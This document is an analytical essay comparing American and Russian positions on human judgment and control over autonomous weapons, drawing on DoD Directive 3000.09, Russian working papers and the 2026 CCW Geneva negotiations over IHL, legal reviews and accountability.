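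The Pentagon has not fully carried out its own plan for responsible AI. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that 2022 plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts still incomplete in April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its ten positions, and the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, cites officials as saying that AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

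### What changed in 2023

The sentence about human judgment in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) is almost the same in the current version, which changes "shall be designed" to "will be designed". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted in an annotated copy that a substantive change to the sentence would have been very significant, because its language on human judgment had been central to the American position at the United Nations. A defense official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

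That is fair for the judgment standard, but the Pentagon added a good deal about AI. The 2023 version includes five ethical principles the department adopted in 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told reporters that adding such principles was part of the reason for the update, according to Breaking Defense (2023). He pointed out that autonomous weapons and AI are not the same thing. The revision also added a requirement that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain a weapon's technology.

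Some changes affected procedure. The Pentagon clarified which weapons need senior review and set up a working group to support the reviewers, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. It also added the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

The definition of an "unintended engagement" became broader in 2023. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covered only force that damaged people or objects the operators had not meant to target. The 2023 version covers any use of force against them, so it includes firing at a civilian car and missing.

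### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, the day In den Bosch circulated his revised draft in Geneva. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS, and none appears to have become public since. The directive's 2023 text is therefore still the best available statement of American policy.

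Trump gave few instructions about what the update should contain. It should ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which could support either a looser or a stricter directive. Agencies must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. Nguyen and Horowitz noted in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command and gives no such role to outside regulators.

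The speed of the rewrite worried Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident, hoping that an ally would then restrict American bases or flights. He asked how the new version would prevent this and requested answers within two weeks.

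Two days earlier, the Senate Armed Services Committee had finished a draft defense bill that would write the judgment standard and the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also make the standard more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its operation, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

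The text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democrats (Coons and Reed, 2026), and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. In the same draft, the senators urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so they were not trying to stop these weapons. If Congress passed these provisions, the department could no longer drop the standard by issuing a new directive.

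American targeting policy also shows signs of change. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) reports that a revised American targeting doctrine anticipates a move from actions initiated by humans to actions initiated by AI under human control. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was retelling a Western media report on an internal document, so the exact wording is uncertain. It quoted a spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff who defended the revision as the product of years of study.

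### Why Washington prefers "judgment" to "control"

The main American argument, made in the 2018 working paper, is that an operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise very little judgment, for instance by reflexively pressing a button whenever the software recommended a strike. The priority for the United States is that a person has thought about the use of force and that the weapon carries out that person's intention.

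This is a sound objection to treating a button as a safeguard, and the concern about automation bias in the Geneva drafts rests on the same point. But it does not show that judgment alone is enough. Suppose the officer who launches the radar-hunting munition has studied the area carefully, and ten minutes later a bus full of civilians stops beside the radar. The officer's judgment was good at launch, but it cannot protect the civilians without some way to recall or limit the munition.

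Washington also has a practical reason to oppose a requirement for human control until the moment of a strike. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons could operate where communications are poor or jammed. The requirement would rule out such weapons in those conditions, where their autonomy is most useful to the armed forces.

At the GGE's session of 2 to 6 March 2026, the American delegation refused to accept the term "human control" in the rolling text and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

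"Care" has a precedent in the directive, which requires people who authorize or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care". The directive's judgment standard does not mention "good faith", which shifts attention to the commander's state of mind. A commander who honestly weighed the available information could meet a good-faith test even if the judgment turned out to be wrong and the weapon could not be recalled. Control is easier to check, because an investigator can find out whether a weapon had a time limit or a working link to its operator.

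Many delegations said the American phrase was not enough to protect civilians or uphold international law. Some opponents of "human control" argued that the term is not part of existing IHL. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether a safeguard addresses this century's problems, even if its wording is not already in the law. The ICRC also wanted more than a restatement of existing rules. Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

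Varella, who follows the talks for a women's peace organisation that supports a treaty, linked the refusal to American use of AI for targeting and to the administration's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The United States had been arguing for "judgment" since long before 2026, so those events cannot have been the origin of the delegation's position, though they may have hardened it.

The choice between "judgment" and "control" may also matter in contracts. Varella quotes the alleged terms of an agreement between the Pentagon and OpenAI, under which the company's AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires judgment rather than control, so it is unclear how often that restriction would apply.

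In September the United States joined the consensus on a text that requires control as well as human judgment, so it had evidently not ruled out the word "control" altogether. The apparent change in word order may have made the text easier to accept. The White House had used "controllable" in June, but it was describing a property of AI systems and made no commitment to other governments.

### An earlier offer to other governments

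The United States promoted its own international guidelines in 2023. That February, a few weeks after the Pentagon revised the directive, the State Department presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It issued a revised version in November for other governments to endorse, and more than fifty have done so. The declaration is not legally binding and covers all military uses of AI, including weapons, logistics and intelligence.

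Governments that endorse the declaration agree that they should review new systems for compliance with the law, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and train personnel to avoid automation bias. They should also give each system a well-defined use, test it throughout its life and be able to deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. Defense personnel should be able to audit how a system was designed and what data went into it. The declaration places military AI within a responsible human chain of command but does not require a person to control each attack.

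Its current status is uncertain. Trump's June memorandum does not mention it and rescinds the Biden administration's 2024 policy on AI in national security. The new policy keeps the emphasis on testing, reliability and the chain of command, but as instructions to American agencies.

### The directive beside the Geneva deletions

Most of the clauses that delegates removed in September have a counterpart in the 2023 directive, though some match more closely than others.

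| Clause dropped in Geneva | Nearest American requirement | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Weapons must "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions | Close |
| Reliable | Reliability is one of the AI principles, and senior officials check it before fielding | Close |
| Explainable | Relevant personnel must be able to explain the technology and data sources | Close |
| Traceable | Staff must understand how the AI was developed, with auditable methods and documentation | Partial: no explicit duty to record each attack |
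| Design and development | The policy applies from design to use | Close |
| Ethical considerations | AI must be consistent with the department's ethical principles | Partial: these concern how people build and use AI, more than whether an attack is right |
| International law beyond IHL | Legal reviews cover all applicable domestic and international law | Close, but only for reviews |
| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | The armed forces may support only weapons consistent with applicable law | Partial |
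| Human review of targets identified by AI | None | None |

The United States may not have asked for all of these deletions, but it openly objected to the clause on predictable and reliable weapons and the paragraph on design and development. It therefore opposed at least some international wording that resembled its own rules.

American diplomats gave a legal explanation. A government can order its armed forces to do something and still deny that international law obliges every state to do the same. The Pentagon, for example, requires legal reviews for every autonomous weapon, yet in Geneva the United States wanted "must" removed from the paragraph about them. The United States has never joined the 1977 treaty that makes such reviews an obligation, so it treats them as a matter of policy.

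This explains the American effort to change "must" to "should" well, but it is a weaker explanation for the loss of clauses that already used "should", such as the one on predictable and reliable weapons. In the Political Declaration, Washington had asked dozens of governments to accept similar measures, also worded with "should".

A second possibility is that the United States accepts such safeguards as long as it alone decides what they mean. Under the directive, American officials decide how much judgment is appropriate and which personnel are relevant, and the department can amend any provision. The Geneva text is not binding, but other governments could still cite it against the United States. This explanation fits the differences between the two documents, although the American delegate did not give it as a reason in the public meetings.

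The policy may also have been changing while the delegates negotiated. A new directive was due that week, so American negotiators had reason to avoid endorsing words that the Pentagon might be about to drop. The instruction to remove barriers to deployment suggests that it might drop them, although the memorandum itself demands reliable and controllable AI. The new directive's wording will be the best test. If the Pentagon keeps "explainable", "auditable" and "reliable", a change of policy cannot explain why American diplomats opposed similar language in Geneva.

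## What does Russian doctrine say about human control?

Russia accepts that people must keep control over autonomous weapons, but it wants each state to decide what that control consists of. Its delegate repeated this position to the committee preparing the Review Conference in the week after the September session. According to the United Nations transcript, which software generated from the interpreter's English, the delegate called human control important for ensuring compliance with IHL and said states should choose its "specific forms and methods". The delegate also said that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no convincing arguments for additional preventive restrictions or prohibitions. The delegate added that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce the kinds of harm that IHL addresses.

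The delegate described this position as unchanged, and the documents support this. The Russian Federation's *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), a paper for the GGE, already said that the forms and methods of control "should remain at the discretion of States". Russian papers have repeated the phrase almost word for word since then.

Most of what the public knows about Russian doctrine comes from papers like these, which diplomats wrote for other governments. They show which positions Russia will defend in Geneva and New York but reveal much less about the orders Russian officers receive.

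### Existing law and the advantages of machines

Russia's 2024 national contribution to the UN Secretary-General lists uses of autonomous weapons that the law already forbids: indiscriminate or disproportionate use, use against civilians, and use without precautions to protect civilians. The person who plans an operation decides whether and how to use the weapon. Russia's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) also lists bans on causing unnecessary suffering and severe, lasting damage to the environment. Since these rules cover every weapon, Russia concludes that they need no adapting, and in the 2021 paper it opposes both a binding instrument and a moratorium.

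Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, binds Russia but not the United States, which never joined. It requires a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful. Russia accepts this duty but points out that the article neither prescribes a procedure nor requires states to publish the results. It is willing to share good practice voluntarily, within the limits of national security and trade secrets, but considers a common review procedure unnecessary.

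Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can spare civilians. In 2018 it compared them to guided bombs, which hit the same target more accurately than unguided ones. A second Russian contribution, submitted in 2025 on military AI in general, attributes some of the harm in war to operators' errors, their mental or physical state, and their "moral, religious, ethical attitudes". Tired and frightened people do make mistakes, but including ethical attitudes is odder, because they might lead an operator to refuse an unlawful order as easily as to hate the enemy. The contribution does not explain which Russia means, and it gives no casualty figures or test results. Gerald Mako, writing in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), rejects the argument, citing Russia's own drone attacks in Ukraine.

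Russia also raises the supposed advantages in diplomacy. When it voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2024, it complained that the text dwelt on "challenges", "concerns" and "negative consequences" (Russian Federation, 2024). It wanted any discussion to give the benefits equal attention.

Russia has become more resistant to ethical arguments for restricting weapons. In documents from 2021 to 2025, it said that the principles of humanity, the public conscience and human rights could not be the "absolute and sole sufficient condition" for restricting a weapon. That wording left room for them as one reason among several. In a June 2026 working paper for UN consultations on military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) went further and called it counterproductive to bring ethical considerations or human rights law into the discussion.

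The June paper is relevant to the September deletions. Canada and Israel, not Russia, had openly objected to ethics and to international law beyond IHL. The paper covered military AI as a whole and did not comment on the Geneva draft, but it shows that Russia had put similar objections in writing three months earlier. This makes what the Washington Post reported about Russia in the closed session somewhat more plausible.

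### A definition that leaves out most existing weapons

Russia's 2024 contribution defines a lethal autonomous weapons system as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" intended for combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". This definition excludes any weapon that has a crew, that is itself a munition, or whose operator takes any part in its mission.

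The radar-hunting munition is autonomous under both the Pentagon's directive and the text that the GGE adopted in September. Russia's definition excludes it because it is a munition, regardless of how it finds its target. The table applies Russia's definition, and the exclusions in its earlier papers, to this and other systems.

| System | Autonomous under Russia's definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
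| Remotely piloted drone, such as the MQ-9 | No | A crew on the ground operates it |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | No | It is a munition |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles under supervision | No | The ship has a crew, and Russia leaves out existing automated systems |
| Landmine | No | The Defence Ministry's definitions exclude mines |
| Uncrewed vehicle that picks its own targets but has an operator who can stop it | Unclear | The power to stop it may or may not count as involvement |
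| Uncrewed ground vehicle that fights with no operator at all | Yes | It meets every condition |

Russia's 2019 working paper for the GGE opposed discussing uncrewed aircraft at all because it considered them "a particular case of highly automated systems" and therefore not autonomous weapons. That description fits a remotely piloted drone, but a future combat aircraft that chose and attacked targets without an operator would fit the definition of an autonomous weapon. The paper does not explain why such an aircraft should be exempt.

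Russia openly wants to keep existing weapons out of the discussion. In its 2018 paper, it said that no autonomous weapons were yet in operation and that the GGE could discuss only what future ones with "advanced" artificial intelligence might be like. Russia has repeated in later papers that governments should not put existing highly automated systems into a special category that needs immediate restrictions. It argues that automation makes these systems selective and accurate enough to comply with IHL. Rules based on this definition would therefore apply to very few of the weapons armies now have.

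The narrow wording dates from 2019. In 2018 Russia had quoted its Defence Ministry's working definitions, under which an "autonomous weapons system" could operate by remote control, by itself, or by a mixture of the two. Under that definition, even a remotely operated gun carriage would be autonomous. The ministry may have wanted a general term for uncrewed equipment, while the diplomats needed a term for what a treaty might restrict. Russia has not said why it changed the wording, and it is unclear whether the ministry still uses the older version.

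In its 2018 paper, Russia also objected to defining autonomous weapons solely by their ability to identify targets and give the command to strike. Such a definition would include weapons already in service. Russia argued that it would also imply that governments wanted to reserve these functions for people, although a machine may perform them better in some conditions.

In September 2026, Russia accepted a definition based on the functions of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. Accepting this wording was a real but limited concession. Türkiye's delegate noted, in the United Nations transcript, that paragraph 25 is descriptive and leaves future understandings open. Russia can therefore argue for its own definition again if negotiations on a protocol ever begin.

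Russia said in its June 2026 paper that discussing restrictions on military AI would be premature until states have agreed on a "basic language", including a definition of AI itself. States do need to know what they are restricting, but in its 2025 contribution Russia also asked for a definition that anticipates future technology, makes sense to everyone from engineers to ethicists, and does not limit technological progress. A government can delay talks on limits for a very long time by insisting on all of this first.

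### What counts as control

The 2024 contribution lists eight methods of control, and the two later papers on military AI repeat them with minor changes. To limit or stop a weapon's use of force, a state can restrict the types of target or the duration, area and scale of an operation, and can make sure someone can intervene in time and deactivate the weapon. The other methods are to make the weapon more reliable and tolerant of faults, test it in realistic conditions, let only trained people operate it, and supervise its production and disposal.

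Russia says in its papers that states can ensure control by means other than "direct control". For example, an officer can set a munition to attack only one type of radar, in one valley, for twenty minutes. Russia counts these limits as control even if nobody can recall the munition after launch. Treaty supporters would also count these limits as control, though many would ask for more.

Supervising a factory is harder to regard as control over an attack. Good manufacturing, testing and training make a malfunction less likely, but none of them lets anyone direct, limit or stop the weapon once it is searching for a target. Russia's list does not rank the methods or say how many a state must use. Read literally, the list would allow a government to claim human control over a weapon because it was well built and its operators were trained.

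According to the 2019 paper and both national contributions, the control system of an autonomous weapon should allow "a human operator or the upper-level control system" to change how the weapon operates, including by switching it off. This comes closer to a minimum requirement, and the verb in the Russian original of the 2019 paper can mean "must" as well as "should".

This requirement is weakened by its wording and by its absence from the latest paper. An "upper-level control system" might be a headquarters with officers in it or software that supervises a swarm of drones, and the papers do not require a person to be in charge of it. The June 2026 paper also omits the sentence containing the requirement, and mentions intervention and deactivation only as one possible method among others. The omission may not signal a change of policy, since the sentence was also missing from the 2021 paper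 and returned in 2024.

The requirement is also hard to reconcile with the definition. If an autonomous weapon fights without any involvement of an operator, it is not clear how an operator can be ready to step in. Russia may mean that the operator takes no part in the mission unless something goes wrong. On a stricter reading, a weapon with an off switch and someone to use it would not count as autonomous.

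Elsewhere, the two national contributions describe much stricter human control. They list measures that could reduce risk, including "continuous operator monitoring" and a way for the operator to end a combat mission in an emergency. A weapon that had lost its radio link could not meet that description. But Russia presents these as measures that could be effective, on the same footing as training and protection against unauthorised access, and does not make them a condition for using the weapon.

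Russian papers are more definite about responsibility, which they assign to the official who gives the weapon its mission and orders its use. This official should understand how the weapon works, decide whether using it is advisable, and plan how to use it. The 2025 contribution adds that control is based on the information available when a person decides to use force. Much of this resembles what Washington calls human judgment. Mako similarly reads the Russian position as oversight through mission planning and the authority to abort, without a person in the loop for each engagement.

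### Accepting the words, rejecting the standard

Russia has never objected to the term "human control", which the American delegation refused to accept in the rolling text in March 2026. Russia said in 2018 that it did not doubt the need for human control over machines, and in 2021 that it was committed to such control however advanced the machines became. *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Vorontsov, 2025), delivered to the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025, called control "an important limitation". It added the usual reservation that states should choose the forms of control, so the term commits Russia to very little.

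Russia rejects any adjective or measure that would let others judge whether a state has enough control. In its papers, it calls "meaningful human control" and "form and degree of human involvement" inappropriate, saying they have no general relation to law and politicise the discussion. In 2018 it also doubted that anyone could develop criteria for how "significant" a person's control over a machine was. In its 2025 contribution, Russia extended the objection to "context-appropriate human control and judgement", almost the exact phrase in the rolling text, and to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

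The complaint that these terms do not come from the law is weak, because "human control" does not come from IHL treaties either, and Russia uses that term freely. Russia also cannot object to the qualities themselves, because greater reliability is the first method on its own list of controls. In its 2021 paper, Russia recommended limits on targets, duration and area because they could make autonomous weapons more predictable. In its June 2026 paper, it even counts reliability among the advantages of military AI, then calls the same concept subjective when it appears in a list of safeguards.

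The paper's criticism of "responsible" military AI offers a better explanation. The paper asks who would decide whether a state's use of AI was responsible, and by what criteria. It predicts that the leading countries would write rules to suit themselves and constrain "undesirable" countries. Russia does not make exactly this argument about human control, but the same worry would apply to any standard that other governments could use to assess Russian weapons.

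Russia was somewhat more flexible in the negotiations than in its papers. On 2 September its delegate offered to help define the disputed technical terms, although the June paper had called it inappropriate to introduce such concepts at all. At the end of that week Russia joined the consensus on a text that requires control and human judgment. Türkiye stated for the record that these words create no legal standards beyond existing IHL. If Russia understands them the same way, it could accept them without giving up anything in its earlier papers.

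Russia's doubts about measuring control have some merit when the standard is a word like "meaningful", but less when applied to several items on its own list. An investigator can check whether a weapon had a time limit, a boundary and a working means of deactivation. The December 2025 draft included much the same measures, so Russia and treaty supporters disagree less about which measures are useful than about whether other states may require them.

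### The internal rules

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is public and specifies which officials must approve a weapon and what they have to check. Russia's diplomatic papers mention internal rules without setting them out. The main one is the 2022 Concept of Activities of the Armed Forces in the Development and Use of Weapons Systems with AI Technologies. The 2025 contribution gives its title and year but does not describe its contents. Mako writes that it sets internal guidelines for human accountability, but does not quote any.

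The 2019 working paper describes a nationwide system for checking new weapons. Inspectors examine prototypes at every stage of development and again when the equipment is in service. They check performance, environmental impact and compliance with Article 36. This resembles part of the American process, but the paper does not name the body in charge or explain what would lead that body to reject a weapon. The paper mentions no extra approval for autonomous weapons, and no exemptions or waivers.

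The 2025 contribution gives broader assurances that Russian legislation "fully provides for" the guiding principles on autonomous weapons that CCW parties approved in 2019, and that military regulations and training for all personnel cover IHL. It cites no particular law or regulation for either. Russia may well have detailed secret rules, and Article 36 does not oblige it to publish its reviews. But an outsider cannot tell from these papers whether a Russian commander needs anyone's permission to use a weapon that selects its own targets, or whether Russia's own rules require the override it describes in Geneva.

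President Putin's public remarks do not settle this either. In December 2022, the year of the Concept, he called for more active use of AI "at all levels of decision-making" in the army, according to TASS's *Artificial intelligence to be used in army decision-making* (2022). He was talking about making command and communications more stable and efficient. An army could follow that instruction under strict rules on human control or very loose ones.

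## Is existing law enough, as both governments argue?

Neither government has published its case against new rules as a single argument, but what their delegates have said in Geneva fits together roughly like this:

1. International humanitarian law (IHL) binds states and people whatever weapon they use, so it already binds anyone who uses an autonomous one.
2. IHL already forbids attacks on civilians, indiscriminate attacks, attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and attacks without feasible precautions.
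3. A new rule on autonomous weapons would therefore either repeat one of these prohibitions or forbid something the law now allows.
4. Repeating the law is pointless, and forbidding lawful weapons is wrong, especially if autonomy makes attacks more precise.

If all of this is true, states do not need new rules.

Hardly anyone in Geneva disputes that IHL applies to autonomous weapons or that it forbids indiscriminate attacks. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. An officer who releases a munition with no idea what it will hit already violates the ban on such attacks.

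A new rule can specify how people should carry out a duty they already have, which makes it harder to accept that it must either repeat the law or forbid something lawful. Most countries punish dangerous driving, for example, but also set speed limits. A speed limit forbids some driving that would have been safe, but drivers know in advance what they have to do, and police can measure speed more easily than they can judge carelessness. Much of the dispute in Geneva is about whether autonomous weapons need similar rules.

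### "Regardless of the technology used"

On the afternoon of 3 September, the two governments disagreed in open session about what it means for IHL to apply. The December draft had called IHL "applicable regardless of the technology used". In den Bosch had cut the phrase that morning to address an American concern, and the Russian delegate asked for it to be restored, according to the United Nations transcript.

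The American delegate repeated that mines and incendiary weapons have their own rules, but was willing to say that some IHL rules apply whatever technology an attacker uses. The example was Additional Protocol I's ban on attacking undefended places "by any means whatsoever". The Russian delegate, who did not remember hearing this objection before, read the phrase differently, arguing that all of IHL applies to every weapon and that technology affects only how it applies. In den Bosch left the phrase in brackets and moved on.

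The two readings are compatible, but the American one makes it harder to argue, as both governments do, that existing law is enough. States negotiated CCW protocols on mines and incendiary weapons even though the general duties to spare civilians already covered them. If those duties had been enough, there would have been little need for the CCW.

Russia could answer that those protocols dealt with known harm. The following week its delegate objected specifically to "preventive" restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript. Good rules are hard to write for weapons that few people have seen in use. But states banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had put them into general use, and both the United States and Russia have joined that protocol.

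### Law and good practice in the same text

The main American objection in September was narrower and easier to defend than the claim that existing law is enough. On Thursday morning the American delegate asked that the text state legal principles accurately and make clear when a measure was not a legal principle, according to the United Nations transcript. The distinction matters because a government that omits a sensible precaution looks like a lawbreaker if the text presents that precaution as law, and a government may treat a legal duty as optional if the text presents it as advice.

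Differences in treaty membership make it harder to describe the law accurately. Additional Protocol I binds Russia but not the United States or Türkiye, which have not joined it. Customary international law, the rules that states follow in practice because they regard them as law, also binds states outside the treaty. But governments disagree about which of the treaty's rules have become customary, so a legal requirement that applies to Russia may not apply to the United States.

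A government that accepts such a sentence also risks having others later cite its agreement as evidence that the rule is customary law. Türkiye's delegate tried to prevent this on 4 September by saying, according to the United Nations transcript, that accepting "must" did not mean accepting that the paragraphs reflected settled customary law.

#### Legal reviews of new weapons

The draft's paragraph on legal reviews called for reviews in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, a phrase borrowed from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Türkiye asked the Chair to delete the phrase because it came from a treaty Türkiye had not joined. The American delegate suggested deleting "must", so that states would carry out reviews in accordance with their legal obligations. India preferred to keep "must" and insert "existing" before "obligations", while Panama thought the draft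 had already solved the problem.

These qualifiers make the sentence accurate, but they also keep it from adding any new obligation. Russia would have to review new weapons because it has already promised to, and the United States would have to do only what it was already obliged to do. The qualifiers are the only reason the paragraph is redundant, as both governments say new rules would be.

The December draft had offered another accurate wording, which listed reviews among several measures that states "should" take "in addition to their legal obligations". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) wanted that phrase removed so that the measures could become the basis for legal rules. But anyone worried about confusing law with good practice had reason to keep it.

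Another dispute was over weapons that change after their review. An update to targeting software can change what a weapon attacks, whereas a shell made to the same design stays the same. The December draft therefore called for states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

In September the American delegate said the United States could not accept the later version of this provision. Russia called a subparagraph redundant and asked for its deletion. It apparently meant the same provision, but the automatic transcript leaves out the subparagraph's letter. The British delegate said the provision was badly drafted because it tested whether the modification complied with IHL, when it should have tested whether the modified weapon could still be used lawfully. Brazil recalled that the United States had once offered alternative wording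 for the provision.

France told the committee preparing the Review Conference that the adopted text lacked a provision on modified weapons. At the same meeting, the American delegate said the group needed more time to consider when and how to review them. That request makes it hard to dismiss the provision as redundant. Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon but does not specify when an update makes an old weapon new. The Pentagon's own directive addresses this by requiring a substantially changed autonomous weapon to go through both senior reviews again.

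### What the ICRC would add

According to Varella, the ICRC told the group in March that the text should restate existing rules, clarify how they apply to autonomous weapons, and add specific measures for the problems these weapons raise. The United States opposes new rules, but its position on clarification is closer to the ICRC's than that opposition suggests. In the week after the September session, the US delegate called for "further elaboration of how existing IHL rules apply".

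Applying the rules evidently takes some effort. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held workshops on the first four mornings of the September session, where delegates could work through realistic combat scenarios and the legal questions they raise, according to UNODA's meeting page. The institute has also written a field manual on the subject.

Both governments have also accepted specific measures before. According to Digital Watch's summary, the group agreed by consensus in 2023 that states should limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations. These limits give officers specific measures they can plan to meet the general duty of precaution.

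The ICRC wants to go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would cover development as well as use, and would include any weapon triggered by a person's presence or contact. The ICRC would also restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature".

The proposed ban on targeting people rests partly on the need for sensors to recognize soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, whom IHL protects. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not pose a significant risk of attacking these soldiers or civilians. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, which human rights law allows to use force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and terrorists.

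The restriction to objectives "by nature" addresses the risk that a target's status will change between launch and strike. A tank is a military objective because of what it is. A civilian bus becomes one while it carries soldiers and stops being one when it returns to civilian use. If an autonomous munition is launched while soldiers are on the bus, it may strike after they have left. The ICRC considers this risk much lower for tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

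The two governments can fairly object that a new rule would forbid lawful attacks. Suppose an enemy uses a civilian radar station to direct its missiles. The station is then a lawful target, but the ICRC's restriction would bar a commander from sending an autonomous munition to find and destroy it. The commander could still attack it with a weapon that a person aims, but that might endanger a pilot or fail if the enemy jams communications. The ICRC is asking states to accept those risks because they cannot be sure the station will still be a lawful target when the munition arrives.

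In reply to the broader objection, Pakistan argued that a safeguard need not already appear in IHL. This argument is sound, because every rule of IHL was once new. It does not answer the American objection to describing a new rule as an old one, but delegates could avoid that objection by adopting the safeguard and calling it new. The governments would then have to debate whether the safeguard was a good idea.

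### Weapons that surprise their users

On 3 September Switzerland's delegate asked how anyone could comply with international humanitarian law without being able to predict a weapon's effects, for instance when assessing collateral damage.

The United States and Russia can reply that the law already covers this problem, since it already forbids an officer to use a weapon whose effects he or she cannot anticipate and limit. The ICRC itself sees the draft's provisions on anticipated effects and predictability as ways to carry out the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. The American delegate also complained that some of the draft's prohibitions overlapped with neighbouring paragraphs.

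But the ban on indiscriminate attacks applies when an officer is about to launch, and that officer has to rely on what engineers and testers learned months or years earlier. A rule on predictability would require the state to do that engineering and testing in advance. Australia made a related point about testing when it told the group that realistic simulations "inform the judgment required" for lawful use, according to the United Nations transcript.

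The United Nations transcript of an earlier meeting shows that In den Bosch had also extended the predictability clause to cover a weapon's effects as well as its operation. A munition may operate exactly as its designers intended and still have an effect they did not foresee, such as setting fire to a fuel store they did not know was there.

In response to Russia's complaint that nobody had defined the four terms, a speaker from the University of Nottingham offered definitions of each on 3 September. The speaker added that binding instruments and codes of practice in AI and robotics already use these terms.

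The terms had been in and out of the text for months. In January, Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the latest draft had dropped them, and they were back by the summer. On the morning of 3 September, In den Bosch took out "explainable", which Chile, Pakistan, Austria and others regretted. That afternoon the American delegate said the United States would prefer to delete the whole clause but was willing to keep working on the concepts. Israel supported deletion. The United States had thus asked openly for the cut a day before the closed session on Friday, when delegates removed the three remaining terms.

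### Who answers for a mistake?

States agree that people remain responsible for what autonomous weapons do, but they disagree about whether that is enough to hold anyone to account. In den Bosch told Reuters in March, in an article carried by ThePrint, that some see a need for new rules to bridge "supposed accountability gaps".

Suppose a munition destroys the radar of a civilian airport. The officer who launched it had good reason to think it would ignore such radars, and the engineers had tested it honestly. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so probably nobody has committed one. The state may still have to pay compensation if the strike violated IHL.

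Defenders of existing law can point out that when a fin jams on a guided bomb, the deaths may be an accident rather than a crime, and IHL does not require a guilty person for every civilian death. This argument works well for rare failures that investigators can understand. It is less convincing when software selects the target, because investigators may have nothing to examine unless the weapon was designed to keep a record. Without one, they may be unable to tell an accident from a reckless launch. Pakistan defended the traceability clause on these grounds.

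Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is meaningful only if humans have meaningful control over the weapon. That is too strong if it means control during flight, because a court can punish an officer who launches a munition recklessly even if nobody could have recalled it. The argument is more convincing when applied to control before launch, because an officer who could not set any limits on the weapon, or did not know what they were, has a reasonable defence.

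Delegates had not settled what "accountable" meant. For consistency, Russia wanted the paragraph to include both "responsible" and "accountable." The American delegate asked for time to consider whether the two words were synonyms or whether accountability meant punishing people who had broken a rule.

### Does autonomy make attacks more precise?

If autonomous weapons hit their targets more accurately than people do, a rule that delays or prohibits them could lead to more civilian deaths. Russia makes this argument openly but gives no figures.

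Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, and Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar, argue in an article republished by Asia Times that a weapon's accuracy does not make its use lawful. They say that proportionality is a qualitative judgment about a particular situation, and that numbers only make it look precise. They also doubt that developers can get enough good data from wars to train reliable systems.

A Russian drone attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians on 6 July, according to the New York Times. The Russians had programmed the drone to fly towards the station, and an AI system on board selected the exact point to hit, probably the propane tanks. If that account is right, the software worked accurately, and the civilians died because somebody had decided to attack the station.

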